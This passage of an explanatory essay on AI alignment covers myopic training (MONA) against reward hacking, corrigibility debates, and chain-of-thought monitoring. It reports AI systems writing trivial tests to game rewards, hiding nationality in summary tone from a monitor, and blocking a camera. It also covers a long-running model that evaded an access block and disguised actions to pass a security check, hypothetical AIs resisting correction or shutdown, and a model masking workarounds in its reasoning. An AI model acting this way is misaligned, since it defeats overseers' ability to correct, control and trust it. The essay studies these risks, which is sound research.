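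| Thorough | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.69 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they earn a higher total reward. MONA uses only the reward from the step in which the model writes its tests, which is 0.07 for trivial tests and 0.09 for thorough ones, so it favours thorough tests.

In ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher measured rewards than MONA but worse code, which did badly on separate, high-quality tests that the model had never seen.

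In the second setting, the model accepted or rejected invented loan applications. It first summarized each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made its decision using only the summary. The researchers designed the data so that every Welsh applicant deserved a loan and no English applicant did. Judging by whether income exceeded expenses gave the right answer only 70% of the time.

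Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the model's performance fell sharply. It seems to have encoded nationality in the tone of its summaries. For one teacher whose income barely exceeded her expenses, the summary emphasised how little money she had left when the application listed her as English, and was more favourable when it listed her as Welsh. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

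The third setting was a gridworld based on a 2015 proposal by Stuart Armstrong. An agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in two. The researchers varied the horizon from one step to the whole game. With good approval, the one-step agent pushed in a single box as intended. Agents with long enough horizons learned to block the camera.

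### What the experiments leave open

The coding result depended partly on luck in how the grader scored tests. Filan asked why MONA didn't also train the model to write trivial tests, which were correct and easy to write. Lindner thought the grader probably preferred more comprehensive tests, although it had been told to judge only validity and correctness. If it had given trivial and thorough tests the same grade, MONA would not have trained the model to favour either. He thinks this preference makes the grader a realistic stand-in for a person, who would find it odd to see the same easy test every time. Both methods used the same grader, so the grader can't explain why ordinary training led to cheating and MONA didn't.

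The model also sometimes cheated within the second step by writing code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this by penalizing long programs. Lindner accepts that MONA isn't meant to prevent such cheating. He argues that cheating within one step is easier to catch, because the model has fewer ways to do it and can't first lead people into a situation they don't understand.

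He was less sure why MONA worked on the loans. A summary might reveal an applicant's nationality by accident, and a MONA model would then earn reward in the second step for noticing. He suspects the model might have found such a clue with stronger training. The researchers were also surprised that the model included useful facts in the first step, since it earned nothing there for doing so. The applications were short and the summaries could be any length, so the model could repeat nearly everything. He expects performance would have dropped if the applications had been long and the summaries short.

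Language models of the time were already good at simple programming, so Farquhar and colleagues told their model it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions, which gave training something to improve. Without the instruction, ordinary training still led to cheating, but the model learned nothing new with MONA. In another setting, two agents bid in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected them to learn to collude under ordinary training. The agents tried several ways of colluding but never settled on one, so ordinary training doesn't always lead to the hack.

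Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for very realistic demonstrations but hadn't achieved them, partly because training language models over many steps was difficult when they began. The experiments are good evidence that shortening the horizon can remove a particular incentive to cheat, but poor evidence of how much less useful it would make a real coding agent built by a company.

### Why the overseer must not wait for results

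When Farquhar and colleagues tried the obvious improvement of basing approval on actual outcomes in the loan task, the cheating returned, even though training still looked only one step ahead. After the model wrote a summary, a frozen model, which no longer learned, made the loan decision, and approval of the summary depended on whether that decision was right. The model learned to write more positive or negative summaries depending on the applicant's nationality, and the tone influenced the frozen model's decisions.

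Approval therefore has to depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. This is a real sacrifice, because it rules out running the engineer's code and learning from what happens. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of compromises, from the safest to the least safe:

| How the overseer decides on approval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Asks whether the step would help if the overseer finished the task | The agent learns only steps the overseer could follow up |
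| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The agent can learn steps that the overseer understands but couldn't carry out |
| Asks a prediction market or a team of researchers | They may foresee a high reward without noticing that it comes from cheating |
| Finishes the task in a simulator | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
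| Lets the agent finish the task for real and uses the result | The same as ordinary training |

They expect predicting a step's usefulness to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their experiments with language models. Judging a plan is usually easier than making one, as supporters of scalable oversight also argue, so the agent can become better than its overseer.

The overseer's predictions needn't be very accurate. When Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the gridworld, a one-step agent no longer did the task reliably, but an agent that looked somewhat further ahead did. Lindner gave a range of about 5 to 15 steps as an example of what might work. A shorter horizon left the agent incompetent, and a longer one led it to block the camera. The safe range narrowed as the approval became less accurate. He said that random errors are fairly harmless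 but that a consistent bias in people's judgement could be more of a problem.

### How much ability is lost

In all of these experiments, the extra reward from ordinary training came from cheating. Giving up that reward meant losing nothing anyone wanted, so the results provide little evidence about cases where a long-term strategy is both surprising and good.

Farquhar and colleagues' example of such a case is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players at first thought it was a blunder, and only later understood that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance.

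Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example is less damaging than it looks. Commentators found the move unusual but took it seriously once they had seen it, and so did Lee. Other opening moves that computers have discovered look bad until someone plays out the next ten moves or so, in a game of about 200. A team of experts with time to explore might therefore approve of many moves that none of them would have played. Filan suggested training a Go program with MONA, using approval from a program that plays like a good amateur, to see how far it could surpass its overseer. This would measure the loss of usefulness much better than the loan applications did, because Go has clear rules for who wins.

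In theory, how well MONA performs depends on the overseer's judgement. If the overseer's approval perfectly measures how well the best possible player would do after each step, MONA learns to play perfectly. If it measures how well a particular expert would do, MONA learns to do at least as well as that expert. A better overseer therefore reduces the usefulness lost to a short horizon.

Lindner concedes that MONA may produce less capable AI than ordinary training could with well-specified rewards or lucky developers. But he expects it to produce AI well beyond human ability, perhaps capable enough to automate alignment research. He argues that, as a researcher, he often recognises a student's proposal as excellent even though he would never have thought of it himself. This is a fair argument for generating ideas, but it is less convincing for projects whose value becomes clear only after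 months of results, since approval can't depend on the results of the agent's own project.

Lengthening the horizon a little doesn't always help, either. Suppose an agent has to choose between two paths with these rewards:

| Path | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that counts only one step takes the upper path, which happens to be the better one. An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path. An agent that counts all three takes the upper path again. Lindner said that because of cases like this, the team found no set of assumptions they were happy with that would guarantee MONA's safety. An agent may take the first step of a long hack simply because that step also brings a high immediate reward.

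The loss of usefulness also depends on the length of a step. Lindner imagines letting an agent work for an hour and then judging its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and judging the result. He would choose the longest step in which the agent couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't recover from. A more competent agent can do more harm in an hour, so its steps would have to be shorter. An eight-hour task needs eight judgements with one-hour steps but 480 with one-minute steps, and each of the 480 is based on less information. Approval is already expensive to collect, and Lindner thinks it probably costs more than MONA saves in computation.

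### Ngo's objection

In 2020 Richard Ngo argued that a far-sighted overseer can bring back the problem that short-sighted training was supposed to remove. Filan put a version of his argument to Lindner. Suppose an AI is writing a book, and its overseer judges the first paragraph by imagining how the rest will go. The overseer correctly predicts that the book will sell well, but doesn't notice that it will sell because it is effective propaganda for AI. The AI then gets approval for starting a long-term manipulation.

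Lindner agreed that such behaviour could earn the highest possible reward under MONA. He thought training was unlikely to find it, because the early steps of a hack usually look strange and earn less approval than honest work. Filan answered with a deliberately far-fetched example of an AI that makes chemicals. One chemical happens to make the overseer slightly woozy and pleased. The overseer foresees approving of the result and so approves now, which rewards the AI for making the next chemical a little stronger. Every step earns approval, so training could find this path without any planning. Lindner had no reason why this would fail, and said the question was how often such stories would be realistic.

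The danger arises when an overseer can see that a plan will succeed but not how. An overseer who can't foresee the reward won't approve of working towards it, and one who sees exactly how the AI will get it will object. Lindner thinks the dangerous case is uncommon, although he accepts that it could arise with prediction markets. But Filan's example of an AI that sets up a company seems quite ordinary. An overseer may be confident that the company will make money without knowing how. People approve of such plans all the time, and Lindner said he had no general answer for how to design approval that avoids the problem. Better forecasts could even make it worse if the overseer didn't also gain a better understanding of how the results come about.

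### What long-running models have done

Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because they thought those systems were too weak, and their work too unimportant, to justify the loss of usefulness. Lindner noted that training chatbots on human feedback is already close to MONA, because it typically optimizes a single response. Training agents for long tasks is less like MONA.

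OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. Its persistence made it useful. The model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in mathematics. In another project, it found a faster way to train a small language model, which was used in several later record-setting entries in a public competition.

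Persistence also made the model harder to contain. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction on what they could reach, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. In the training project, it was told to report its results only on an internal channel, but the competition's rules asked for public submissions. It spent an hour finding a way past the block on outside access, then submitted its work publicly. In another case, it disguised what it was doing to get past a security check. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this behaviour, and the company paused access to the model.

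OpenAI then built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole, because a series of acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable one. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account, though that is a short period and OpenAI was judging its own work.

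### Long tasks and long-term goals

None of this shows that the model had goals beyond its tasks. In the cases OpenAI describes, it broke rules to finish the work in front of it. It told the user that it was getting round the security check, which would be odd if it were hiding a plan for later. A model can also seem to defy an instruction that it has forgotten. OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a session went on, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

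A system can also do long tasks without looking far ahead. Models trained to predict the next word write coherent paragraphs, and a MONA agent could finish a week-long project by taking steps that each earned immediate approval. METR's measure of how long a task an AI can complete is therefore weak evidence of how far ahead the AI plans.

Training on long tasks may still encourage longer planning. If a model is rewarded at the end of a week-long task, ordinary training reinforces whatever earlier actions helped, including gaining access it wasn't supposed to have. Rohin Shah, the senior author of MONA, said in June 2026 that developers were running reinforcement learning over a week at most, not over years. He thought the natural prediction was that models would learn to grab short-term reward rather than develop the ambitious long-term goals that would lead them to seek power. This is reassuring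 about present systems, but less so as tasks get longer.

Developers could also lengthen a system's horizon by correcting it, as a 2022 reply to Barak and Edelman described. Suppose an AI tampers with its measurements, and its developers find out a month later and train it not to. It may learn not to tamper, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that people will discover within a month. In the second case, it has to care about what happens a month from now. If 95% of systems had short-term goals and cheated whenever cheating helped them immediately, while 5% had long-term goals and waited, developers who discarded every system they caught would be left with the 5%. The commenter guessed "wildly" that there was a 40% chance that tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

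Another participant objected that businesses would notice tampering because it would cost them money and no AI could hide it every time. The first commenter agreed that it would probably cost them something, but thought businesses could quickly train away any problem common enough to hurt profits. That would remove the visible failures without revealing which lesson the AI had learned. MONA avoids this particular pressure because later discoveries don't change the reward for an earlier step, but its developers would also have to avoid using those discoveries to retrain the system.

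## Whether a correctable system stays correctable as it learns and changes itself

Developers who retrain a system after finding a fault need the retrained system to accept the next correction too. A capable system may also change without retraining, as it learns from its work, thinks about its aims and helps to design its successors. Paul Christiano argues that a system that starts out corrigible enough will tend to become more so. His critics think it could pass every test and still stop accepting correction later.

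### The basin of attraction

In the post *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) uses the word more broadly than the 2015 paper of the same name. He describes a corrigible system as one that helps people find out whether they built the right AI and fix any mistakes. It keeps them informed and in effective control, and helps ensure that later systems do the same.

He has in mind an "act-based" agent, which does what its overseer wants in the short term. It turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it to, so designers don't need a correcting term like Armstrong's to balance its incentives. If the overseer doesn't want the agent to protect its goals from change, the agent follows that preference too.

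Most agents would build successors that share their own preferences. An agent with a slightly distorted version of its overseer's preferences would therefore pass on the distortion, and later generations might add to it. But a corrigible agent wants its successors to share the overseer's preferences. Even if it understands those preferences only roughly, it knows the overseer would want the next version to understand them more accurately.

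Christiano gives no numbers, but a simple calculation illustrates the difference. Suppose an agent has ten errors in its understanding of what the overseer wants, and each new generation adds two. If every agent copies its own preferences into its successor, there are 30 errors after ten new generations. If each generation also removes, on average, half the errors it inherits, the average number falls to 7, then 5.5, and settles at about 4.

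Christiano calls this a broad "basin of attraction", because systems that start anywhere inside it move towards the same acceptable result. He compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

He thinks getting into the basin is fairly easy. An agent doesn't need a detailed model of human values to predict that people want the off button to work and don't want to be lied to. Judging whether a plan would mislead someone is also easier than inventing a misleading plan. A smarter agent should make these predictions better, so developers will get plenty of evidence before systems become dangerous. An agent that defers only because deference serves long-term values it shares with the overseer is more fragile, since a slight difference in values would make them adversaries.

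Christiano admits that his argument isn't formal. Some small changes to a mind would ruin its corrigibility, so developers have to design systems in which such changes are unlikely. A system that learns corrigibility through training may also fail to stay corrigible in unfamiliar situations. He thinks the most plausible remedy is adversarial training, in which developers look for situations that make the system fail and train it on them.

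Yudkowsky worries that a more intelligent system might reconsider the principle behind its deference and reach an extreme conclusion, so he wants a principle simple enough for people to formalize and check. Christiano expects corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, and doubts that the system would treat it as a separate principle to reconsider. Christiano's view is plausible, but it assumes that the system will keep reasoning this way as it tries to improve its own reasoning.

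### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, doubts that a general wish to help people would create a basin. He imagines an AI that gets 90% of its possible utility from giving people what they want and 10% from something irrelevant, such as smiles. If it gave up on smiles, it would probably get 90 points out of 100. If it gradually nudged people into caring about smiles too, it might get 82 points from helping them and 9 from the smiles, totaling 91. The AI therefore scores higher by its own measure if it keeps its flaw, even though people would regard the result as a catastrophe.

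Harms concludes that the AI must want people to be able to correct it, and *0. CAST* (Harms, 2024) proposes making this its only goal, an approach called Corrigibility as Singular Target. The AI would aim to keep its principal, the person or group in charge, able to understand, guide and correct it. Obedience follows from this goal, because giving orders is one way a principal corrects an AI.

Other proposals combine corrigibility with a goal such as curing cancer. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Harms argued that the added goal brings back the usual reason to resist shutdown. He also expects any goal about the wider world, even one people agree with, to become distorted as the AI improves itself. If corrigibility is the only goal, the AI's only reason to keep running is to serve its principal, and an order to shut down removes that reason.

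Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, give examples that show how strict the goal is. An agent told to throw away all the food in a pantry fails if it donates the unexpired cans to a food bank, because it is pursuing an aim of its own. An agent that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust also fails. Harms accepts that such an AI would be extremely vulnerable to misuse and should answer only to wise people. Potham and Harms suggest technical limits that would block certain harmful actions whatever the principal ordered. These limits would have to work outside the AI's goal, or they would bring back the competing goals the design is meant to remove.

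Harms also tried to define corrigibility mathematically, with a formula meant to reward an AI for giving people influence over the outcome. It took how well things would go, by a given set of values, if a person acted on those values, and subtracted how well they would go if the person acted on different ones. He later found that an AI could raise its score by making the subtracted part worse. Only in that part did people act on their real values, so the AI could make the world as terrible as possible whenever people did so, which in real life is most of the time. Harms has withdrawn the formula. None of the other researchers who read his work seem to have noticed the problem, so people don't necessarily understand a formula just because it is short enough to read.

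### Flaws that do not show

Jeremy Gillen, formerly of MIRI, agrees that corrigibility is a good target but doubts that developers can reach it by finding and fixing faults. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), he compares the task to building a new kind of cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak they see, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To prepare for that, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake, one that covers waves, rust and human error.

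In a laboratory, an AI has little control and hasn't yet thought much about itself. Gillen lists flaws that might appear only later, after the AI has helped with, say, ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself and examined why it does what it does. For example, a system might behave well because it seeks the approval of an overseer it imagines. If the imagined overseer doesn't become smarter along with the system, the system may eventually be able to fool it easily.

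Retraining may also hide a fault rather than fix it, because it can teach the model to pass the test without removing the cause. Developers usually can't tell which has happened.

The earlier calculation changes if tests can't detect half the errors. Suppose the agent starts with five visible errors and five hidden ones, and each generation removes half the visible errors it inherits, then adds one error of each kind. The tenth generation has about 2 visible errors and 15 hidden ones. Tests now find fewer errors, but the total has risen from 10 to 17.

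In a basin, the AI is supposed to help by pointing out its own hidden flaws. Gillen thinks that the AI, like the researchers, would have to guess how it would change in circumstances it hasn't yet met, and that once it has changed, it may no longer want to help. A commenter on his essay asked why there couldn't be a period in between, when the AI notices the change starting and reports it. People losing their religious faith, for instance, may have doubts long before they stop believing.

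Gillen accepts that some changes could be gradual enough for developers to intervene. But he expects many to be sudden, because a system may drop a habit as soon as it learns that the habit works against its goals. He also compares developers to a pastor trying to talk someone out of their doubts, which works only sometimes. His concession about gradual changes weakens his case a little, because even a few early warnings would show developers where to look.

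Gillen agrees that every fault developers fix improves the odds, but he thinks the benefit runs out quickly once the visible faults are gone. He also doubts that it would help much to train the AI slowly through each change while developers look for new problems, because a researcher AI at or above human level could recognise corrigibility tests and pass them regardless of its goals.

Gillen concludes that this route is "near guaranteed to fail". The shipbuilding argument supports a weaker conclusion, that success in tests is poor evidence about conditions nobody has tested. His stronger claim comes from imagining designs for an intelligent system and counting the flaws that every test would miss. He acknowledges that this exercise could overestimate the risk, because it rewards people for thinking up unlikely flaws. When a commenter asked whether he was assuming that the AI lacked any real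 motive to be corrigible, he replied that many motives would produce the same test results. That is true, but it doesn't show how often training produces each motive.

Gillen's arguments have persuaded Harms that the basin makes the task look easier than it is. Harms now points out that two minds can be similarly corrigible without being similar in design. If no neural network could be perfectly corrigible, the best one might come close, but perfect corrigibility would require a completely different kind of system, which small adjustments would never produce. He still prefers corrigibility to other targets. In Liron Shapira's *AI Corrigibility Debate*, he said it might leave people with ten problems to solve instead of eleven, while Gillen thought that pursuing it in this way hardly helped.

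### Drift under reflection

A system may also change its goals without anyone retraining it. In an online exchange in 2020, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagined a corrigible AI that studies psychology to understand its supervisor better. It learns how deeply she cares about her best friend, and because it tends to adopt her attitudes, it starts to care about the friend too. Then it wonders what would happen if the supervisor tried to hurt the friend, and resolves to obey her in everything except that. The AI is then no longer corrigible, even though the exception will probably never matter.

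The AI in this story learns something true, and the new knowledge interacts with an old instinct in a way its designers didn't foresee. It makes no factual mistake, such as believing that the supervisor will always like her friend. Byrnes compares a mind built from many instincts and habits to a large, messy machine that gets a kick with every new thought. Such a mind may want to keep going in the same direction, but it can't know what a thought will do to it until it has had the thought, and by then it may not want to change back.

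A commenter replied that this could happen to an AI with any goal. An AI trained to make money might decide that it would earn more if it enjoyed its work, change itself to enjoy it, and end up working for nothing. The commenter expected a more intelligent agent to be better at keeping its goals stable, just as an adult who knows which buttons would scramble their brain can avoid pressing them, while a toddler has little chance of doing so. The commenter also thought that if such an agent started with a definition of corrigibility that was 95% right, it would help people get the rest right.

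Byrnes replied that an AI might become dangerous before it became good at keeping its goals stable, and that making it more capable wouldn't necessarily change that order. He also questioned what 95% right could mean. An AI that always did what its supervisor wanted, except when that would wipe out the frogs of the Amazon, would seem more than 99.9% corrigible. But it would resist any attempt to remove that exception, because the changed AI might let the frogs die.

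The frog example is a serious problem for the basin, because it shows that a system can behave almost perfectly and still be outside the basin. Whether the system is inside depends on whether its remaining flaw gives it a reason to protect that flaw. A second goal, however small, usually gives it such a reason, while a mistaken belief about what the overseer wants doesn't necessarily. This supports Harms's case for having only one goal, although in Byrnes's story the second goal grew out of the first.

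Byrnes admitted that his story was made up and treated the AI rather like a person, but he thought the same was true of the original argument for the basin. He suggested that designers might save an early copy of the system, run it occasionally, and let it reverse any changes it judged harmful. The copy would then face the difficulties of a weaker overseer judging a stronger system. He also suggested a cleaner design in which people could prove that learning preserved the system's goals.

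### Why a proof about a smarter successor is hard

Deep Blue's programmers trusted it to play well without knowing what moves it would make. An agent that builds a smarter successor needs similar trust, which Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares called Vingean reflection in a 2015 paper of that name. They showed that even a perfectly logical agent has trouble justifying that trust.

Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of mathematical axioms, that an action is safe. It wants to build a successor that uses the same axioms and follows the same rule but finds proofs much faster. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, since it doesn't know what they will be. It needs a general guarantee that, for any action b,

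if the axioms prove that b is safe, then b is safe

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove the statement "if these axioms prove that action b is safe, then b is safe" only if they already prove that b is safe. An agent that needed this guarantee for every action would therefore need axioms that proved every action safe, including the dangerous ones, which would make its safety proofs worthless.

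The agent can avoid this by giving its successor weaker axioms and adding to its own an axiom that the weaker ones are reliable. The successor would have to do the same for the next generation. An agent that started with ten of these extra axioms would run out after ten generations, and each successor could prove less than its maker even though it was supposed to be more capable.

Trusting successors too readily causes a different problem. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button but can do it on any day. If each version of the agent can prove that a later version will press the button, each can leave the job to a later one, and none ever presses it.

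Later work solved part of the problem by replacing proof with probability. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI described logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. A reasoner that uses it learns to trust its own future probabilities, roughly as a person might trust the opinion they will hold after more study. The method needs far too much computation to be practical. It also addresses only trust in a reasoner's beliefs, so a successor with accurate beliefs could still have the wrong goal.

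Gillen regards logical induction, and work on agents that can approve successors like themselves, as good research into what happens when a system learns or modifies itself. So far, this research explains why it is hard to guarantee that a system will stay correctable, but it doesn't provide that guarantee for a trained neural network. Developers can build successors without a proof, as they do today, but they then have to rely on tests and whatever they understand of the design.

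### Agents that build other agents

A system can remain fully correctable itself and still build something that isn't. The fourth condition that Soares and colleagues set in 2015 was meant to rule this out, but it has been the hardest of their conditions to meet in later designs.

Holtman's agent with an input terminal shows why. Suppose the agent is rewarded for paperclips, and there is a 50% chance that its owners will tell it to make staples instead after the first step. It is building a second machine that will make 10 items a step for the nine steps after that. The second machine could take its goal from the terminal or ignore the terminal and always make paperclips:

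| Second machine | Expected paperclips | Expected staples |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the terminal | 45 | 45 |
| Ignores the terminal | 90 | 0 |

In Holtman's planning world, the present reward function applies to every future step, so an agent now rewarded for making paperclips plans only for paperclips. It has no reason to interfere with the terminal its owners use to redirect it, but it prefers a second machine that nobody can redirect. If the owners later ask for staples, the first agent will switch to making them and may try to stop the second machine, which could be hard to stop by then.

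In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes agents with no preference between shorter and longer lives. Harms, who discussed subagents with Thornley online, understood the proposal to mean that such an agent wouldn't care whether its subagents were corrigible. Harms's reasoning was that the agent would expect people who wanted to stop a subagent to shut down the agent as well, and nothing after its own shutdown would matter to it.

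If this is right, the agent has no reason to refuse an instruction to build only subagents that people can shut down. But without that instruction, it has no reason to devote any resources to a subagent's off-switch. People would have to remember to ask every time and notice every subagent, including any program the agent left running on another computer.

An AI whose only goal was corrigibility would have a reason to give its subagents off-switches without being asked, because a subagent that ignored the principal would reduce the principal's control. This is an advantage of Harms's proposal over designs that aim only at shutdown. The advantage depends on the AI having exactly that goal and being able to tell whether a subagent more capable than itself was corrigible, which is the problem of Vingean reflection again.

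Forbidding subagents wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent can also limit its owners' control by making other commitments. If it signed an unbreakable ten-year contract to supply paperclips, it would constrain its owners much as if it had built a second machine that ignored them. To stay correctable, an agent has to preserve its owners' options in every decision it makes.

### What experiments could settle

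Harms told Wiblin that essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers had tested his idea. Potham and Harms propose experiments but report no results. They would train language models, from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, to be corrigible and nothing else. They would then train the models on other abilities and check whether they stayed corrigible. They would also look for drift over long periods of operation and test the models in situations where they seemed to have something to gain by turning against their principal.

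*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) does report experiments, on a different design that turns nearly any goal into a corrigible version. The agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent changes to its goal without giving up any reward, and takes the action with the highest prediction. Because the prediction already assumes that the goal is safe, the paperclip machine gains nothing by guarding it. Working normally would score 100, and spending the first step guarding the goal would score 90. The machine also ignores future scores when it chooses an action, so it won't accept a lower score now to protect its goal later.

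Hudson found that these goals led to corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and in language models that received them in a prompt. Because a prompt doesn't change the model, this doesn't test whether trained deference survives more training. Hudson also argues that the design discourages an agent from deliberately modifying itself, but that wouldn't prevent the kind of drift Byrnes described, which the agent doesn't choose.

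Cullen and colleagues trained language models to be neutral about shutdown, and the models kept some of that neutrality in an unfamiliar situation. Months of further training would be a harder test. The obedience of ordinary models is even weaker evidence that a system will stay correctable, since Harms thinks systems such as GPT-5 are correctable only because they are weak.

A better test would use deliberately planted flaws. One team could train a model to defer to people, then give it ten flaws that make it less corrigible in particular circumstances. A second team, with the model's help, would try to repair it using tests that can reveal only five of the flaws. After the model had been trained further on unrelated skills, the first team would count the remaining flaws.

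If Christiano and Harms are right, the model should report some of the five flaws that the tests can't reveal, and the number of remaining flaws should keep falling. If Gillen is right, the second team's tests should soon find nothing while most of the hidden flaws remain. The researchers would also need to run the experiment on a model that hasn't been trained to defer, because any capable model might detect some of its own flaws.

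Repeating the experiment with larger models would show whether the share of hidden flaws reported and repaired rises or falls with model size. A rise would be the best evidence yet for a basin, and a fall would support Gillen's view. Neither result would be conclusive, because planted flaws may be easier to notice than natural ones, and a model that can't yet redesign itself hasn't been through the change that worries Gillen most.

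## Whether people can still read what a more capable system is doing

People may still find a flaw that behavioural tests miss if they can read the system's reasoning. They can read part of it in today's language models, which write out much of their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model, or ask whether its behaviour is regular enough to predict without reading either the reasoning or the numbers.

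### Why hard problems leave a written trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) explains why a model's chain of thought can be informative. Its roughly forty authors include Irving, Hubinger, Shah and Bengio, who have otherwise worked on quite different approaches to control.

Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which pass text up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works only on results from the layers below, so a late result can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token (a word or part of a word) and reads it on the next pass. If one pass allows five steps of reasoning that each depend on the last, and a plan needs twenty, the model needs four passes and has to write down something useful after each of the first three.

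On hard enough tasks, a Transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory. People can normally understand this text because the model learned to write from human text. This matters for control because the most serious harms, such as sabotage that avoids detection, probably take a lot of planning. On easier tasks, models often write out reasoning they don't need, but Korbak and colleagues consider this less dependable, since a model could stop doing it and still complete the task.

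Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final answer and not for the chain of thought it writes first, so training puts little pressure on the model to make its chain of thought look good. Models that exploited flaws in their tests have written things like "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026), the policy researcher Peter Wildeford says that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what happened when OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

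None of this guarantees that the revealing part of the reasoning will appear in the text. Some harmful acts also need little reasoning. For example, an agent with access to a company's records could delete them with one command.

### What could end it

Korbak and colleagues describe four ways chains of thought could become less informative. The first is more of the usual reinforcement learning. If training rewards only correct answers, it doesn't encourage a model to keep its chain of thought in ordinary English, and some models drifted away from it in earlier experiments.

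Training on the chain of thought itself could also make it less reliable as a record of what a model is doing. Developers might reward short or inoffensive chains, but a model penalized for writing "Let's hack" may learn to leave out the words and hack anyway. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out such training, because it might also teach models to reason more safely.

Developers can also apply this pressure by accident. The same weights produce the chain of thought and the answer, so training the answers to look good may change the chain too. And if developers use chains of thought to find and remove opportunities to cheat, the cheating that remains will be whatever the chains didn't reveal.

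The fourth is a change of architecture, the looped Transformer, which sends its intermediate results through the same block of layers several times before it writes each token. If a model has 100 layers and runs 20 of them five times, each token gets 180 layers of processing, so the model can reason more before it has to write. Kahn reports that OpenAI used this method in part of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. Looped models are commercially attractive because studies have found that they can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power.

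OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible. Several of the experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and called for an industry standard.

### Measuring how much a reader can learn

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, which is whether a reader can follow a chain of thought, from coverage, which is whether it contains the reasoning behind the answer. A clear chain of thought can still leave out a step that mattered. The paper proposes having a capable language model grade both properties. It also raises the possibility that AI monitors could understand chains of thought that people can't, in which case people would have to rely on the monitors'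 interpretations.

Another approach is to measure whether a monitor reaches the right conclusion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. One model does a task, a second model answers a question about what the first did, and researchers compare its answer with the truth. There are three kinds of test:

- **Intervention.** The researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the answer.
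- **Process.** The problem has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- **Outcome.** The monitor has to predict something about the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

The score, g-mean², is the share of real cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. This prevents a monitor from scoring well by suspecting everything:

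| Monitor | Real cases caught | Innocent cases cleared | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Flags half at random | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Usually right | 80% | 90% | 0.72 |

Guan and colleagues found that monitors generally did better when the chain of thought was longer, and much better when they could read it than when they saw only the model's actions. OpenAI's later tests had similar results. Developers can therefore make a model somewhat easier to monitor by having it reason for longer, but they pay for every extra token, and customers want cheaper models.

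### A more capable model with less to read

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it writes shorter chains of thought and more often writes nothing or almost nothing.

Most, but not all, of the difference disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of similar length. In one set of health questions, information the researchers added shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave a reason in its chain of thought that seemed independent of that information. In a set of impossible coding tasks, Sol tended to say that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code reorganisation. OpenAI doesn't think this wording is necessarily deliberate concealment.

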